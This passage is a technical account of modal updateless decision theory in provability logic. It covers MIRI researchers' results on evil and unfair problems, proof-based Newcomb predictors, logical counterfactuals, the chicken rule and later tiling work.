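The evil problem built against UDT over PA+1 works the same way, one level higher. On that problem, UDT over PA+1 takes action 1 at levels 0 and 1, action 2 at level 2, and action 1 from level 3 on. UDT over PA+1 and UDT over PA both get the second-best outcome, while "always take action 2" gets the best. UDT over PA+2 gets the best outcome on this problem but not on the evil problem built against it, and the pattern continues for every n.

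### Rewards for provable actions

The theorem relies on fairness, which means that UDT gets the same outcome as any other agent that takes the same action. Soares and Fallenstein warn that PA may be too weak when other agents search for proofs about what UDT will do. If the outcome depends directly on whether such a proof exists, the problem may be unfair, and stronger axioms may not help.

Patrick LaVictoire, another of Fallenstein's collaborators on program cooperation, worked out an example with Herreshoff in which an agent chooses whether to perform an action a in each of two universes. The good outcome occurs in the first universe exactly when PA proves that the agent performs a, and in the second exactly when PA proves that it does not. An agent that always performs a gets the good outcome in the first universe, and one that never performs a gets it in the second, but no modal decision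 theory gets it in both.

Every box is true at level 0, and a theory refers to the universe only inside boxes, so at level 0 it acts the same way in both universes. If it performs action a at level 0, PA cannot prove in either universe that it does not, because a theorem of PA must hold at every level. If it does not perform a at level 0, PA cannot prove in either universe that it does. Either way, the theory loses in one of the universes.

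Giving the agent more axioms makes no difference, because □(φ → ψ) is also true at level 0 for every φ. Modal UDT's first check therefore always passes at level 0, and it takes action 1 there whatever its axioms are. This means PA can never prove that it takes action 2. Modal UDT therefore fails, for every φ, on a problem that rewards agents for provably taking action 2, even though an agent that always takes action 2 wins. Without fairness, the optimality theorem is false even when the axioms are chosen after the problem.

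### Newcomb's problem with a predictor that uses proofs

In February 2015, Fallenstein and Soares wrote modal UDT as a short Haskell program. They extended an evaluator for provability logic that Mihaly Barasz and Herreshoff had used to check whether two agents cooperate. Their version could compute what modal UDT does on a given decision problem.

They tried it on the unfair version of Newcomb's problem described earlier, in which the predictor fills the opaque box only if PA proves that the agent will take one box. The program computed that modal UDT takes its default action, whatever that is. Fallenstein and Soares thought they had proved a different result on a whiteboard. When the program's output contradicted that result, they checked their argument, found a mistake, and then proved by hand that the program was right.

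The computation is short enough to do by levels. Suppose UDT searches for proofs in PA and, for each outcome, considers taking one box before taking both:

| Level | Opaque box | Agent takes | Proof on which it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | full | one box | one box implies $1,001,000 |
| 1 | full | both boxes | both boxes imply $1,001,000 |
| 2 | empty | both boxes | both boxes imply $1,001,000 |
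| 3 | empty | one box | one box implies $1,000,000 |
| 4 and above | empty | its default | none |

At level 0, every implication counts as proved, even an impossible one. At level 1, the agent can "prove" that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, because it did not take both at level 0. The same proof works at level 2, since taking both did yield that amount at level 1. At level 3 that proof fails, and the agent uses the proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000, which was true at the only lower level where it took one box. From level 4 on, no implication has held at every lower level, so the agent takes its default action.

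The agent takes both boxes at levels 1 and 2, so PA cannot prove that it takes one box, and the opaque box is empty. The agent gets $1,000 if its default is to take both boxes and nothing if its default is to take one. An agent that always takes one box gets $1,000,000.

The order in which the search checks the actions also matters. If it checks taking both boxes first, the agent never reaches its default action. The only implication that continues to hold is that taking one box yields nothing, so the agent takes one box and gets nothing.

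### A stronger predictor

LaVictoire conjectured that escalating modal UDT would do better with a predictor much stronger than the agent. This agent moves to a stronger system after each failed search, using PA+n for the nth. It can then prove in later searches that the earlier ones failed, because each system assumes the consistency of those before it. The environment would depend only on the agent's action and on which action PA+m proves it will take, with m larger than the agent's total number of searches. LaVictoire expected that the predictor could always prove what the agent does, and that the agent would choose the best action on the assumption that the prediction is correct.

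Jessica Taylor, who was for a time a research fellow at MIRI, disproved both parts in May 2015 in *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*. Two small environments are enough. The agent chooses between α and β, and β always pays 5. The payoff for α depends on whether PA+100 proves that the agent takes β:

| Environment | α pays, if there is a proof | α pays, if there is no proof |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor fails | 10 | 0 |
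| Agent chooses badly | 0 | 10 |

In the first environment, the agent starts by looking for a proof that α pays 10. If it found one, it would take α, and α would really pay 10. PA+100 would then have proved the false statement that the agent takes β. So there is no proof that α pays 10, and the agent eventually takes β because it can prove that β pays 5.

However, PA+100 cannot prove that the agent takes β. Its theorems are the formulas that are true at every level from 100 upward. At level 100 and below, "PA+100 proves that the agent takes β" is automatically true, because no lower level is 100 or above. So α yields 10 at these levels, and at level 100 the agent's first search succeeds and it takes α. The predictor therefore fails to predict the agent's actual choice.

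In the second environment, the agent can prove that taking α gives 10 only if it can rule out a proof in PA+100 that it takes β. This would require proving that PA+100 is consistent, and the systems the agent uses are too weak to prove that, so it takes β and gets 5. This time PA+100 does prove that the agent takes β, so the prediction is correct. An agent that always takes α gets 10, because PA+100 is sound and cannot prove that such an agent takes β.

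LaVictoire's obstacle would remain even with a stronger predictor, because no modal theory could win in both of his universes if they used PA+100 instead of PA. A commenter on the post thought one could, since an agent could do one thing if its proof search succeeded and another if it failed. But when evaluated by levels, both universes automatically produce the good outcome at every level up to 100, so any modal theory acts the same way in both at level 100. To win in both, it would have to perform action a at that level in one universe but not in the other.

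Taylor suggested using PA together with every true Π₁ statement as a predictor that can always predict modal UDT. Π₁ statements have the form "every number has property P", where P can be checked mechanically. The true ones include the consistency of PA+n for every n.

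## Counterfactuals and later decision theory at MIRI

The optimality theorem compares modal UDT with other agents in the same problem. In *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein calls such comparisons physical counterfactuals, because they concern what would have happened if a different agent had been in UDT's place. Logical counterfactuals concern what the same agent would have got if it had acted differently. Fallenstein thought logical counterfactuals were what people really care about, but that physical ones were easier to analyse.

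The group had discussed both on the first morning of Easwaran's visit to MIRI. They started with physical counterfactuals because these seemed easier, and to their surprise they soon had the first version of the theorem.

Modal UDT relies on logical counterfactuals. It evaluates its own actions by what follows from them, not by what another agent would get. Fallenstein wanted an observer to be able to judge an agent by the same kind of reasoning. Soares had already tried an algorithm that runs UDT's search on any agent and universe and reports what the agent should have done, but it gives wrong answers for very simple agents. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, an agent can choose High, Med or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and always chooses Low. PA proves that this agent does not choose Med, and therefore that choosing Med yields 3. If the search considers Med before High, it recommends Med.

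### When an action leads to an outcome

Fallenstein's definition excludes such proofs. Let A₁, …, Aₘ describe the agent's action and U₁, …, Uₙ the outcome, as before. Under it, action i leads to outcome j if GL proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ and does not prove ¬Aᵢ.

GL proves a formula without variables exactly when the formula is true at every level, so we can apply the definition using a table of levels. Action i leads to outcome j if the agent takes action i at one or more levels and outcome j results at all of those levels.

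The definition gives no answer when the agent takes action i at no level, a case Fallenstein describes as not having enough counterfactuals. For example, it gives no answer for High or Med if the agent always chooses Low. Fallenstein thought this reasonable, because filling in this agent's choice puts ⊤ and ⊥ into the universe's formulas, where they are indistinguishable from any other ⊤ and ⊥.

The counterfactuals can also be ambiguous, when the agent takes an action at several levels with different outcomes. Fallenstein's example is a problem that gives the better of two outcomes to action 1 if PA is consistent, and to action 2 if it is not. If UDT over PA considers action 1 first, it behaves as follows:

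| Level | UDT takes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 | worse |
| 1 | action 2 | worse |
| 2 | action 1 | better |
| 3 and above | action 2 | worse |

Action 1 has the worse outcome at level 0 and the better one at level 2, so it leads to neither. UDT takes action 2 only at levels where PA is consistent, so PA can prove that action 2 implies the worse outcome, and UDT acts on that proof. Fallenstein had expected UDT to find no proofs and take its default action. UDT does badly here, but the fact that action 1 leads to neither outcome is a warning that it might.

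Fallenstein calls the agent and universe fully informative if every action leads to some outcome. In that case, modal UDT takes an action that leads to the best of these outcomes, say j. If UDT found a proof that some action implied a better outcome than j, that action would lead to the better outcome, since GL does not prove that UDT avoids the action. But j is the best outcome that any action leads to, so there is no such proof, and the search stops at j.

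If GL does prove that UDT avoids some action, UDT gets the best outcome on the list, as in the choice between $5 and $10. Fallenstein counted UDT as optimal in this case too, but called the whole result rather trivial. UDT chooses its action using the same implications that appear in the definition of optimality.

By this standard, UDT over PA loses nothing by its choice on the evil problem built against it. It takes each action at some level and gets the second-best outcome every time, so both actions lead to that outcome. This fits the intuition that if UDT had chosen differently, the copy of UDT inside the problem would have done so too. The same intuition applies to the theory "always take action 1" on its own evil problem, but this theory never takes action 2 at any level, so the definition gives no outcome for that action.

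### The odd counterfactuals of playing chicken

In a follow-up post, Fallenstein described a problem where the definition gives a wrong answer instead of none. There are two actions and three outcomes. Action 2 always gives the middle outcome. Action 1 gives the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent does not take it, in which case it gives the worst:

P₁ = a₁ ∧ ¬□¬a₁

P₂ = a₂

P₃ = a₁ ∧ □¬a₁

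Some copies of the post print the formula for P₁ in place of P₃ as well. PA proves only true statements, so any agent that really takes action 1 gets the best outcome. UDT over PA takes action 2:

| Level | UDT over PA takes | Outcome | UDT over PA+1 takes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 | worst | action 1 | worst |
| 1 | action 2 | middle | action 1 | best |
| 2 and above | action 2 | middle | action 1 | best |

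UDT over PA takes action 1 only at level 0, so A₁ is equivalent to □⊥. Every formula of the form □φ is true at level 0, including □¬A₁, so action 1 gives the worst outcome there. PA therefore proves that action 1 implies the worst outcome and that action 2 implies the middle one, and UDT takes action 2.

Fallenstein used Löb's theorem to reach the same result, showing that PA proves A₁ → □¬A₁. Suppose PA proves this implication. Then it also proves that action 1 implies the worst outcome. UDT's search always stops by the time it reaches action 2 and the middle outcome, so UDT can take action 1 only if PA also proves that action 1 implies the best or the middle outcome. Since an action cannot have two outcomes, PA would then prove that UDT does not take action 1. So if the implication is provable, it is true. PA can carry out this argument itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves the implication.

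By Fallenstein's definition, action 1 leads to the worst outcome and action 2 to the middle one. The agent and universe are fully informative, so there is no warning of a mistake, and UDT's choice counts as optimal. Fallenstein traced the mistake to the chicken rule, which modal UDT follows implicitly. UDT takes action 1 only at a level where PA "proves" that it does not, which is the only situation where action 1 is bad.

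The post's remarks conflict on whether a stronger proof system would help. This depends on the order in which UDT considers the actions. If it considers action 1 first, as in the table, UDT over PA+1 ignores level 0, finds that action 1 gives the best outcome at level 1, and keeps taking it. A problem that defeats this agent must punish action 1 when PA+1 proves that the agent does not take it, and each stronger system needs its own version of the problem.

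If UDT considers action 2 first, however, it fails on the original problem over every PA+n. It takes action 2 at every level up to n. At level n+1 it can rule out that action 2 gives the best outcome, so it takes action 1, which it has not taken at any lower level. This makes □¬A₁ true, and the outcome is the worst one. At every higher level UDT takes action 2.

None of this contradicts the optimality theorem, because GL cannot prove that the problem is fair. Fallenstein suspected this but did not check it. Comparing "always take action 1" with an agent that takes action 1 only at level 1 confirms it. Both agents take action 1 at level 1, but the constant one gets the best outcome there and the other gets the worst.

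In the comments on *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein welcomed a suggestion to refine the definition with PA+1, PA+2 and so on. The refinement would settle the ambiguous problem described earlier. Action 1 always has the better outcome in that problem from level 1 on, so UDT over PA would count as having chosen badly. The refinement would not help with the odd problem, because UDT over PA never takes action 1 after level 0.

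### Why an agent has to play chicken

Agents that choose by provable implications need the chicken rule even in very simple universes, so dropping it is not a remedy. Benson-Tilsen proved this in *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014) for agents that search possible payoffs in a known order, and later replaced the result with a more general theorem in a forum post.

The agents in the theorem have finitely many actions and learn about the universe only by asking an oracle whether PA proves that a given action implies a given payoff. The theorem assumes that PA proves such an implication for every action, and that the agent reaches a decision whatever the oracle answers. A simple universe looks up the agent's action in a table and returns the payoff listed, which can be any natural number.

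Benson-Tilsen showed that an agent that gets the highest available payoff in all simple universes must play chicken, which means checking each action in turn and taking it if PA proves that the agent does not take it. If the agent finds no such proof, it must take the action with the highest provable payoff. The order in which it checks the actions may depend only on the payoffs of actions it has already checked.

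Benson-Tilsen's proof applies Löb's theorem repeatedly, but the idea is easier to follow level by level. At level 0, the oracle answers yes to every question, and the agent takes some action. At level 1, the oracle gives the true payoff of that action, while every other action still seems to imply every payoff. Each time the agent takes a new action, the oracle gives that action's true payoff from the next level on. Once the agent repeats an action, the oracle's answers stop changing, so the agent takes that action at every later level.

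If the agent repeats an action before it has tried all of them, there is an action that it takes at no level, and its behaviour does not depend on that action's payoff. For example, an agent choosing between $5 and $10 might take the $5 at levels 0 and 1, and it would do the same if the $10 were $1,000. To do well in every simple universe, the agent must therefore try every action before it settles on one. Each time it tries a new one, it takes an action that PA "proves" it does not take, which is the chicken rule. Modal UDT may settle earlier, because its list of outcomes is finite and nothing can beat the best one.

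In the 2014 report, the agent keeps the first payoff it can prove for each action. The only search order that guarantees success starts with the highest possible payoff for every action, much as modal UDT does. Benson-Tilsen found it unappealing that an agent must impair its self-knowledge, and doubted whether a UDT agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code.

An agent could avoid the difficulty by using physical counterfactuals, searching for proofs about what other policies would achieve in its place. Benson-Tilsen noted that this would give correct answers in universes where the outcome depends only on the agent's actions. He nevertheless studied agents that reason about their own output, to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction.

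The theorem's assumptions exclude many interesting universes. If a second agent also relies on a proof oracle, PA may be unable to prove any payoffs, because it cannot rule out that the other agent's oracle answers yes to everything. Benson-Tilsen also thought that requiring an agent to decide under all possible answers might be too strict, since an agent that never halts on some answers might still do well if those answers never occur.

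In a simple universe, an action has the same payoff at every level, so trying it at a level where PA is inconsistent gives the right information. Fallenstein's odd problem is not a simple universe either, because the payoff of action 1 depends on what PA proves about the agent, and UDT tries that action at a level that gives the wrong answer.

### What MIRI's papers took up

The modal UDT posts had little visible influence on MIRI's formal papers. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) presents an algorithm called proof-based UDT, which is modal UDT's search with policies in place of actions. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* contains the same algorithm for actions. Both papers cite Benson-Tilsen's report, but neither cites the modal UDT posts. The resemblance is unsurprising, since Fallenstein co-wrote both papers at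 about the time of the posts.

The papers differ on a point that Fallenstein had also raised about Slepnev's post. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* concludes that PA can never prove that UDT does not choose a particular policy. This is too strong, because PA does prove that UDT leaves the $5 if UDT considers the $10 first. *Two Attempts* states the result accurately, saying that either UDT gets the best outcome or PA cannot prove that UDT avoids any particular action.

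*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* uses the term "physical counterfactual" in another sense, for CDT's practice of changing an action while holding fixed everything causally separate from it. The paper also describes a game by Slepnev in which UDT loses to a worse predictor, much as the better reasoner fails to win in evil problems. A human and a UDT agent that can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The human expects UDT to predict any choice, so the human writes 9 and UDT writes 1.

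MIRI's research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), lists logical counterfactuals as an open problem. The problem is to determine what would follow for other algorithms if a deterministic procedure chose an action that it does not choose. The agenda mentions the work on program cooperation as a promising approach but does not mention modal UDT.

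*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, again uses the choice between $5 and $10, to show how an agent can take the $5 because of a spurious proof. It cites a 2013 note by Fallenstein that predates the modal UDT posts. For Löb's theorem, it cites an introduction by LaVictoire, which MIRI announced in *New report* (2015) on the day the forum opened to the public. It cites other forum posts, but none on modal UDT.

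Some passages in the survey still come close to Fallenstein's points. Demski and Garrabrant observe that considering a different agent in a decision problem already divides the world into an agent and everything else. An agent inside the world cannot take this division for granted. Physical counterfactuals have the same difficulty because they assume that an observer can swap one agent for another.

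The survey also discusses agents that occasionally take unexpected actions to learn their consequences. One way to do this is to have the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do, a rule that closely resembles the chicken rule. What the agent learns this way can mislead it. An employer who can read the source code of an applicant for a security job might overlook a rare, unpredictable theft, but would not hire an applicant who steals routinely. An agent that learned about stealing only from its unpredictable thefts would overestimate the value of stealing. UDT in the odd problem underestimates the value of action 1, also because it judges the action by the unusual circumstances in which it takes that action.

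### Updateless decision theory in recent work

Demski's recent work on UDT relies on probabilities instead of proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents tile, meaning that they keep their properties over time. Earlier work on tiling concerned agents that had to prove that their actions met some criterion, and Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle. *Understanding Trust* sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of UDT.

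*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to relax the assumptions of their theorem. It describes the theorem as showing that an agent using the original version of UDT never strictly prefers to modify itself if its prior probabilities are coherent and it is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs. Logical omniscience does not settle which mathematical truths the agent should start with. For example, the consistency of PA does not follow from PA.

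In a later essay, Demski found a limit on UDT much like Fallenstein's. Decision problems in the essay can call an agent's decision procedure but cannot read its source code. Demski focuses on problems in which the agent's beliefs after an observation match the statistics its decisions produce. UDT supplies an optimal procedure for each of these problems, but no single procedure that is optimal for all of them, because UDT requires a prior and the problem does not provide one. Demski considers this a real drawback and asks which mathematical truths the prior should contain.

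The prior plays the same role here as the added axiom φ in Fallenstein's theorem, where every fair problem has a suitable φ but no single φ suits all fair problems. Demski's argument does not use provability logic, so the similarity is not evidence that the argument came from Fallenstein's result.
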